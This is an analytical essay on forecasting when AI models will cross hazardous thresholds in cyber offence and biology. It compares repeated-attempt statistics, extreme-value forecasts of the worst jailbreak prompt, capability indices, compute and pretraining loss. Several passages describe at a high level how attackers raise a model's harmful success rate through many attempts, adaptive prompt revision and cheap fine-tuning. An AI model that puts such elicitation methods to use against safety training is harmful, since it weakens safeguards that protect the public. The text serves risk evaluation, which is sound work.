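Researchers checked their method's predictions against data with 10,000 attempts at each problem, in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The predictions were closer to the truth than those of older methods across the models and datasets. This is good evidence that evaluators can predict the benefit of more attempts, at least up to the roughly 10,000 tested.

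The method needs many items, however, because it estimates success rates on the hard ones partly from the overall spread. It is of little use for a single cyber range, where ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of either zero or one in a thousand. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which excludes an attacker who learns from failures. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which fits the same kind of curve to attacks on safety training, warns that the extrapolation may change if the distribution of requests shifts.

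### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success and withstand the failures. Recognising a success can be hard. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98.44% of a set of mathematics problems within 10,000 attempts. But when standard methods had to pick one answer per problem from those attempts, the best result was about 41%.

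Much of cyber offence doesn't have this problem, because an exploit either gives access or it doesn't. Wei and colleagues separate targets that an attacker can reset from targets that record earlier attempts. Someone studying a program on their own computer can restart it as often as they like. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, so only the success rate on the first attempts matters. Failures on a resettable target also cost fairly little. A thousand attempts at Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, would cost $168,000 at the median cost per run, and Wei and colleagues note that cyber attacks can yield far more.

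Laboratory work is at the other extreme because attempts are slow to repeat. In Active Site's trial, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. If each further attempt had the same independent chance, a novice would need 13 attempts, or two years, for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real novices would learn as they went, so they might need fewer attempts, but they could not repeat the work a thousand times. They may also struggle to tell why an experiment failed.

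The fourth premise is therefore strongest for finding and exploiting flaws in software that the attacker can copy. It is weaker for intrusions into a closely monitored network, where reliability matters, and weaker still for biology, although even there the most capable of many novices matters more than the average one.

### The most effective of many prompts

A model in public use may receive billions of prompts, while an evaluator can test perhaps a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict, from a small sample of prompts, how likely the worst prompt in a large set of the same kind is to produce an unwanted behaviour. This likelihood is the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour can still have a measurable elicitation probability, such as one in ten thousand.

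Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p* and spreads out the small values. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly at the highest scores for many distributions. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate Q(n) for larger *n*.

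On this line, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor every time *n* grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the last two are forecasts. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −4 to −3 in the test, so each later logarithm is three quarters of the one before.

| Number of prompts | Logarithm of Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
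| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts in the sample instead of just the top ten, which the method uses.

| Result | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal fit to all |
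|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal baseline extrapolates from typical prompts and usually underestimates the worst one, which supports the fourth premise. Its disadvantage relative to the fit to the ten highest values was much larger in forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a fixed probability. There, the baseline was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average, compared with a factor of six or seven for the other fit.

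An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts made from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 powers of ten. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Larger samples helped. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

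### Does this make tails forecastable?

These results seriously challenge the structural argument. If researchers can extrapolate a hundredfold from a sample that contains no serious failures, the best performance may be no harder to forecast than the average. Angell and colleagues offer some independent support, since they also used extreme value theory to predict the worst case on requests they had not tested.

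But both successes depend on the new prompts resembling the old ones. Jones and colleagues drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. They say they did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model or changes in how people use it. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

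Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, then tested Jones and colleagues' method on prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that had been labeled as toxic. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

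A forecast from a small sample can be too low for two reasons. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the sample, so that a straight line fitted to the sample falls below it. The larger set may also contain a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. In one experiment, especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A random sample of 44 prompts would miss them all about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 would include at least one about 94% of the time. No forecasting method can correct for the missing prompts from the 44 alone if the model's behaviour on common prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones.

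Schwarzer and Niekum's solution was to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures would lie closer to the forecast line. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in that experiment and about three on the real prompts. The method could be useful to a developer who controls the model, but it would be less reassuring for a model whose weights are public, because users could retrain it. The researchers also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk.

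### Skilled and well-funded users

Besides repeating a prompt, a determined user can elicit more from a model with better tools, further training and longer runs. Much of this work happens after the developer has tested and released the model.

Wei and colleagues estimated how much an attacker could improve an AI agent on a small budget. Their agent, built on an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, solved 58% of 36 capture-the-flag exercises on a first attempt. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, they raised its success rate to over 81%. The exercises came from a competition for high school students, so the result doesn't show that $36 would help as much against a hardened target. Their best method revised the prompt after each failure, and it beat repeating the attempt unchanged. A forecast of pass@k based on independent attempts would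 therefore have underestimated this attacker's success rate.

The gain from letting a model use more tokens also depends on the task and the model. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit well above the usual level, scores rose by about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on a set of difficult software problems. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not measure the best they could do.

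McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between typical and best performance is not stable. A stable gap would have counted against the fourth premise. Newer models usually reached higher scores and solved harder tasks when they had large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of each new model's ability. The benefit of dividing a budget among ten attempts, instead of using it all on one long attempt, fell as models got newer on all five benchmarks where they measured it. This comparison covered only six models, but the two trends suggest that both the size and the cause of the gap change.

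More computing time does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but gained almost no successes from a much larger budget. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents whose task was to improve other models. Extra tokens helped an agent refine its initial strategy, but rarely helped when the task needed a different one. If hazardous tasks are like this, a well-funded attacker has less of an advantage over the evaluator than the capture-the-flag results suggest.

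We can use the item model from earlier to calculate how an attacker's budget affects the date. The table gives the success rate per attempt that an attacker needs for a 50% chance of at least one success, and the corresponding gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

| Attempts | Success rate needed per attempt | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 6.7% | −2.6 |
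| 100 | 0.7% | −5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | −7.3 |

Making ten times as many attempts helps about as much as raising the model's ability by 2.3 units, or slightly more. If successive models are two units apart, someone who makes 1,000 attempts could succeed three models earlier than someone who makes one. So if a forecaster's estimate of the number of attempts an attacker can make could be off by a factor of ten, the predicted date could be off by about one model, even with a perfect forecast of ability. This assumes the attempts are independent, so the forecaster also has to know whether the model's failures share a cause.

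### The strongest model

Whether a threshold has been crossed depends on the most capable model that any developer has built. For each release date, McFadyen and colleagues plotted the hardest task that any model had solved by then in at least two of five attempts. Such a record stays flat between releases and can jump when a single model solves a harder task, regardless of how the average model performs.

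The methods for forecasting tails do not extend to future models. Kazdan and colleagues predict what one model will do with more attempts, and Jones and colleagues do the same for more prompts. In both cases, the model stays fixed and the new attempts or prompts resemble the ones already tested. A future model is not another draw from the same distribution, because its developer may have used more computing power or a new training method.

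If evaluators had run GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy thousands of times and learned its exact success rate, they could have predicted how many attempts an attacker using Sol would need. They would still have had to forecast separately how much more capable GPT-6 Astra would be and how much that would raise the success rate on this particular network.

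## Whether general capability scores track hazardous abilities

Predicting when a model would solve Zero Energy required knowing how fast models were improving and how much improvement the network required. A good reply to the structural argument is that harmless tests provide most of this information. Models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at programming and virology, so a general capability score, a single number estimated from thousands of ordinary items, might rise smoothly enough to extrapolate. A link curve, fitted to the results of earlier models, would then turn the forecast score into a chance of success at the hazardous task. If this works, it matters much less that hazardous tests are small and strictly graded, because they are needed only to fix the position of one curve.

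### One number from many benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed an early version of this idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analyzed the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models. The first principal component of these scores, the weighted sum that best separates the models, explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within a family of similar models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families got much more ability than others from the same compute. Pimpale and colleagues' most accurate forecasting method used the same kind of component.

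The method needs every model to have taken more or less the same tests, which becomes a problem when benchmarks saturate within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved it by applying the logistic item model to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is model m's capability, D_b is benchmark b's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. All three were estimated together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The estimation used no information about dates or compute, yet the highest capability estimates rose roughly linearly over time.

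The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. The original trend of 0.55 units a year is equivalent to about 13 points a year on the new scale.

A single general capability score predicts benchmark scores quite well. Ho and colleagues report that it explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The second component distinguished models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

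These percentages come from models that range from very weak to very strong, but forecasters usually care about the few at the top. Suppose a general score explains 80% of the variance on a hazardous test across all models. If the leading models differ in general ability only a quarter as much as the full set, the explained variance shrinks by a factor of 16, from 80 to 5, while the unexplained 20 stays the same. The score then explains a fifth of the variance among leading models. It could therefore be a poor guide to which of the next three releases will cross a threshold, even if it is a good guide to where models will be in three years.

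### Virology questions, long tasks and a company network

Results on the Virology Capabilities Test closely tracked general capability scores in 2025. Epoch AI gives o1 a general score of 142.3, o3 146.8 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9, and the models answered 35%, 44% and 48% of the virology questions correctly. A logistic curve through the o1 and o3 results predicts 51% for Opus 4.5, three points above its actual result. These results are consistent with the optimistic reply, though three models are a weak test of it.

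The general score predicts performance on long autonomous tasks less precisely. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the remaining 40%. The typical single benchmark explained 62%. But in Epoch AI's data, some models with nearly equal general scores had very different time horizons.

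| Model | General score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 122 minutes |
| o3 | 146.8 | 91 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes |

Epoch AI estimated that a five-point gain in general capability score corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The threefold gap in time horizon between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 is 1.7 doublings, which corresponds to about eight points, but the two models' scores differ by only 0.2. Some of that gap is noise. The time horizons have wide confidence intervals, which overlap slightly for these two models, and the two sets of tests sometimes gave a model different amounts of reasoning. Even if only half of the gap is real, it is too large to ignore.

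Cyber offence is a more dramatic case. Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the public notes *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes a straight line through eight of the company's leading models, ending with Opus 4.6, that rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones".

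The hazardous ability and the general score thus jumped in the same model. This supports the claim that abilities rise together and counts against the idea that dangerous skills appear without any sign in ordinary benchmarks. But it would not have helped a forecaster in February 2026, because the jump in the general score was a surprise too. Even with a perfect curve relating the general score to the hazardous ability, a forecaster using Anthropic's trend line would have expected the first success around September instead of April.

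### The scores at which developers took precautions

If each threshold corresponds to a fixed score, the models that first triggered it at different companies should have similar scores. Epoch AI's analysis ends in December 2025, so it covers only the earlier crossings, and it has no score for ChatGPT Agent. Where a triggering model has no score, the table gives the scores of other OpenAI models from about the same time.

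| Threshold | First model to trigger it | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (ASL-3, as a precaution) | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.1 |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | None; o3 had 146.8 in April and GPT-5 had 150.0 in August |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | A model released in February 2026 | None; GPT-5.2, below High, had 152.0 in December 2025 |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None |

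For biology, OpenAI and Anthropic took precautions at scores roughly four to seven points apart, if ChatGPT Agent was somewhere between o3 and GPT-5. At the 2025 rate of improvement, that gap equals three to five months of progress. This agreement is weak evidence for the optimistic reply, because flagship models from the leading developers scored between about 142 and 150 throughout that spring and summer. Any two companies that took precautions then would have done so at similar scores. In addition, o3 scored higher than Opus 4 and came out a month earlier, but OpenAI did not rate it High, so a forecaster who inferred the threshold from OpenAI's decisions would have expected Anthropic to wait longer.

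The scores also mark the point where the companies lost confidence that the ability was absent, which may be far from the point where it begins. Most of the models in Active Site's laboratory trial scored in this same range, and the novices who used them completed the core tasks no more often than those who did not. If real uplift in the laboratory starts at a score of 160 or 175, the companies' 2025 decisions don't show it.

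For cyber offence, the table supports only a lower bound. OpenAI's High threshold seems to lie above 152, and its Critical threshold must be higher still, but no one can say by how much without comparable scores for the 2026 models.

### Ten points on the scale

These results suggest that a threshold's place on a general scale is uncertain by about ten points either way. Models with equal scores had time horizons that differed by the equivalent of about eight points, and the two companies' biology decisions were four to seven points apart even though both were judging much the same kind of written evidence. The uncertainty may well be greater for an ability that no model has yet shown.

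At 13.6 points a year, the general score takes about nine months to rise ten points. An uncertainty of ten points in either direction therefore leaves a window of nearly 18 months for the crossing, even if the score follows its trend exactly. If the best estimate puts the threshold 20 points above today's best model, the crossing is about 18 months away, but it could be as near as nine months or as far as 26.

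The next table adds different slopes. The slowest is the industry's pace before April 2024 on Epoch AI's scale. The fastest is the pace given in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, assuming its trend changed at Opus 4.5. The scales differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.

| Distance to the threshold | 8.3 points a year | 13.6 points a year | 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14 months | 9 months | 4 months |
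| 20 points | 29 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 30 points | 43 months | 26 months | 13 months |

Ordinary statistical error in the slope adds little to the margin of error. If the slope is uncertain by a sixth, the date of a crossing 20 points away is uncertain by about three months. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin grows only from 8.8 to 9.3 months. Better trend data would therefore barely help this forecaster. A study that cut the uncertainty about the threshold's location from ten points to five would help much more, because it would nearly halve the margin.

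If the slope doubles, the forecast falls from 18 months to about nine, as the table shows.

### When the trend bends

The pace of improvement has already changed once across the industry. Epoch AI looked at the 17 models that set new records on its index between late 2021 and late 2025, and found that two lines meeting at a break fitted their scores better than a single straight line. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the break, in April 2024, to 15.5 after it. The date is rather uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

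A forecaster who extended the slower line in April 2024 would have predicted a score 12 points too low for December 2025. Scores reached the predicted level in about March 2025, nine months early. This nine-month error is as large as the error from not knowing where the threshold lies, and the two could easily have added up.

Someone might have been able to correct the forecast by noticing the break early. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubled pace within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. A developer that relied on these alarms instead of a forecast would often start building safeguards too early. That may be acceptable, given the harm that starting late could cause.

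Forecasts also depend on whose trend the forecaster extends. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the break of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and then held the record. Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025 and then sped up by about the same factor. If that is right, a forecaster extending the industry's trend would have overestimated Anthropic's models in 2025, and one extending Anthropic's own trend would have underestimated them in 2026.

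One new model is weak evidence about a trend, as the system cards of spring 2026 show. Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated 1.86 times if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6, because the second estimate depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 followed within days and was only one point above the old trend line. Because it was less capable than Mythos Preview, its result didn't measure how fast Anthropic's best models were improving, and so couldn't show that Mythos Preview was an outlier or that the old trend had resumed. By the autumn METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before.

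General capability may also speed up or slow down at a different time from the hazardous ability. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works best where checking is easy. Exploits are easy to check, unlike a novice's laboratory work, so a faster general trend may bring forward the cyber thresholds more than the biological ones.

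### Training compute

A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before a training run begins, which gives compute an advantage over any score. If hazardous abilities appeared at fixed amounts of compute, the developer could prepare its safeguards before training the model. Epoch AI's estimates for four models make such fixed amounts look doubtful.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute, in operations | General score |
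|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

The openly available gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 14 points higher. Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are guesses from indirect evidence. The GPT-5 figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but Grok 4 would still have used more.

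In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated their compute, so a forecaster would have used the wrong compute figure as well as an unreliable relationship between compute and capability. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but that claim concerns what a company can achieve with compute over time and doesn't imply that a given number of operations produces a fixed level of ability.

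Ho and colleagues tried to estimate this exchange rate. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by a single method at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, more than half of the total gain of 0.55. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.30/0.168), or about six, each year. But the estimates ranged from no fall at all to a factor of 50, mostly because *k* differed between the families.

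Suppose a hazardous ability would take 10^27 operations with this year's methods. Next year it would take about 1.7 × 10^26 on the central estimate, with a range from 2 × 10^25, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, to 10^27, which would be no change. A compute figure may predict the next model in a family well enough when the training method stays the same. Once the method changes, it predicts less well than the general score, which at least reflects the improvement after it has happened.

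### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should track and compare their models' loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This measure reflects some algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can monitor their models better.

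Kaplan agrees that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures in Kaplan's reply, which support this objection. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), so by loss alone it should be the better model, but it scored 12 points lower.

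The loss has not kept to a steady trend either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models learned to find and exploit software flaws during those years, but a forecaster watching only the loss would have seen little sign of it.

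Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Crossing a window of that width would have taken 11 months at the old pace and takes less than seven weeks at the new one. The prediction is therefore fairly precise about when new abilities will appear, but there is no link curve for predicting which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as responding that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

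### Units, and which benchmarks go in

Lewis's complaint that ability has no natural units applies to every score in this section, but much of the problem doesn't affect forecasts. Ho and colleagues note that their equation fits equally well if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Neither change moves a forecast date, because the distance to the threshold and the yearly gain stay in proportion. But if the units are uneven, so that a point near 160 takes more real improvement than a point near 140, a straight trend would bend even if the pace of research stayed the same. Nobody can rule this out, though the index followed two straight lines closely for four years.

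The choice of benchmarks has a more measurable effect. Epoch AI and Anthropic both put the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but o3 is five points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index and nine points ahead on Anthropic's. That four-point difference equals more than three months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, even though the two indexes are careful versions of the same method.

A general score also gets less precise as its benchmarks saturate. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this effect for a simplified version of the index. A result in the middle of a benchmark's range gives a model's capability to within about 0.75 points, while a result of 95% gives it only to within about four points. Developers can keep adding harder benchmarks, but these are also imprecise at first because hardly any model scores well on them.

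### Training one ability alone

Methods that make a model better at reasoning help with most subjects, so developers often improve everything at once, as the optimistic reply assumes. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which improved much more at research work than on the company's index, may be an example.

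A separate score for each hazard would deal with some of this, and Epoch AI now publishes one for cyber offence. It includes many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so it should reflect specialised training that the general score misses. However, a narrower score relies on fewer and more similar tests, whose errors are more likely to be correlated. Epoch AI also calculates such a score only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. This sensible rule means that tasks that every model fails contribute nothing to the estimate.

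### Fitting a curve before anyone succeeds

Those failed tasks matter most for a threshold, and link curves are least reliable there. Suppose that a model with a general score of 145 succeeds at a hazardous task 1% of the time, and a model with a score of 150 succeeds 2% of the time. A logistic curve through these results reaches 50% at a score of about 178. If the second model's true rate is 4%, the curve reaches 50% at about 161. An error of two percentage points in one measurement therefore shifts the estimated score by more than 16 points, which is over a year of progress. Measuring a 2% success rate to within a percentage point takes about 200 independent runs, and most tests of hazardous tasks have had ten or twelve.

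If both models fail every time, the data fit thresholds of 160 and 200 equally well. Ho and colleagues had this problem with the hardest ordinary benchmarks, where nearly all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. An analyst who made the same mistake with a hazardous task would place the threshold too high and expect models to cross it later than they do, which is more dangerous than expecting it too early.

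The virology questions did not have this problem because o1 already answered a third of them correctly, so the forecaster had to extend a curve by only a few points from its middle. No comparable information existed for Zero Energy. A general score from thousands of harmless items could have shown that models were improving quickly, but estimating how far they were from succeeding on the network required results from that network or something very similar.

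## Whether quantities measured inside the task can be extrapolated

General benchmarks could not show how far GPT-5.6 Sol was from breaking into Zero Energy. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities they can measure on the hazardous task itself, or on tasks of the same kind, before any model completes it. The ideal quantity would rise steadily while the success rate is still close to zero, and forecasters would know its value at the threshold.

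### Milestones and expert help

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two ways to estimate success rates that are too small to observe directly. Their milestone method divides a task into ordered parts. Evaluators start the model at each part as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply the results:

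P = P(M_1) × P(M_2 given M_1) × ... × P(M_n given M_(n−1))

Suppose a task has five milestones and a model passes each one 20% of the time. P, the chance of passing all five, is then 0.03%, and 500 complete runs would produce no successes about 85% of the time. If evaluators spent those 500 runs on the milestones, 100 on each, they could estimate P to within about 45% of its value. If later models pass each milestone 30% and then 40% of the time, P rises only to 0.2% and then 1%, but the rise in the milestone rates is easy to see.

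The other method is for models that get stuck. At each step, evaluators sample several actions and rank them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so a model that needs more help gets a lower estimate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of estimate with the true success rates of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on multi-step tasks. The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, as it would in a real attack, the estimates were too low because the models had reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. For seven of the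 ten tasks, the 97.5% confidence interval missed the true rate. The step counts on "The Last Ones" instead overstated how often models finished, so a forecaster can't apply one standard correction to partial credit.

The expert-help estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with the true rates. This is partly because the formula halves the estimated chance of success at each step where the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, even when almost any suggestion would have worked. A model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimate of about one in a thousand.

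Researchers still use milestones, but for a different purpose. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what evaluators can conclude about a long series of attempts if the model has failed every test at every milestone. The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases. With four milestones, a 10% chance of passing a milestone on each try, and 100 tries across all milestones, the chance of finishing is just under 1% if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, and 99% if the attacker keeps all earlier progress.

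Whether failures erase progress also affects what a record of failures can rule out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that if a model fails ten times at each of four milestones, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. The claim holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if they erase none. Someone studying a copy of a program keeps each discovery, while an intruder on a monitored network may have to start again. The calculation also assumes that the model's chances are never better in a real attack than from the evaluators' prepared starting points. Evaluators can't check this assumption with the test itself.

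Milestone rates could give early warning on a task with a known route if the model passes each milestone at least some of the time. If it always fails one milestone, the product of the rates is zero, however much the other rates improve. Højmark and colleagues tested the method only as a measure of what models could already do, and did not test whether the estimates follow a trend from one model to the next. Zero Energy also had no known route on which to place milestones.

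### Very rare successes and early fine-tuning

Evaluators can also measure a tiny success rate directly by sampling until they have seen enough successes, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did for small language models in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. If it takes *K* samples to collect *r* correct answers, the estimated success rate is about *r*/*K*, with a relative error of roughly 1/√*r*. A hundred successes therefore give a relative error of about 10% whether the true rate is one in ten or one in 10,000, but collecting them at the lower rate takes about a million samples.

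Performance that looked like zero on an ordinary test followed a scaling law when measured this finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues used that law to predict the code-writing performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with an error of 0.05%. This is good evidence that a series of zero scores can hide a usable trend. But the forecast was for a small model in a series the researchers had trained themselves, and on some tasks performance accelerated in a way the usual scaling law could not fit.

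Long attacks make this kind of sampling expensive. If one run in a thousand succeeds, it takes about 10,000 runs to see ten successes, which would cost $1.7 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A developer or government could pay that, but the result would apply to only one network.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to get an early signal of an ability. Fine-tuning on examples of a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker the models that could succeed. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to models without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks that included school mathematics and general knowledge, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

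If effective scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it grows fourfold in less than eight months. That much warning would be useful, but the estimate holds only if a gain in efficiency advances an ability as much as the same gain in compute, which Snell and colleagues did not establish for hazardous tasks.

Fine-tuning also needs worked examples. They are plentiful for school mathematics, but there are few for attacks on hardened networks, and nobody could responsibly compile them for making a biological weapon. Where examples do exist, fine-tuning has the further benefit of showing what an attacker with access to a model's weights could achieve by the same method.

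### Task length as a common scale

The most widely used candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability, such as 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits the curve

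S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, β sets how quickly success falls with length, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The scale has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. A forecaster can also ask experts how long a hazardous task would take them, even if every model has failed it.

Ord's constant failure rate gives a simpler curve, on which success halves with each additional *h* of work:

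S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is the model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes with probability *p* is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32h, and its 99% horizon is 0.0145h.

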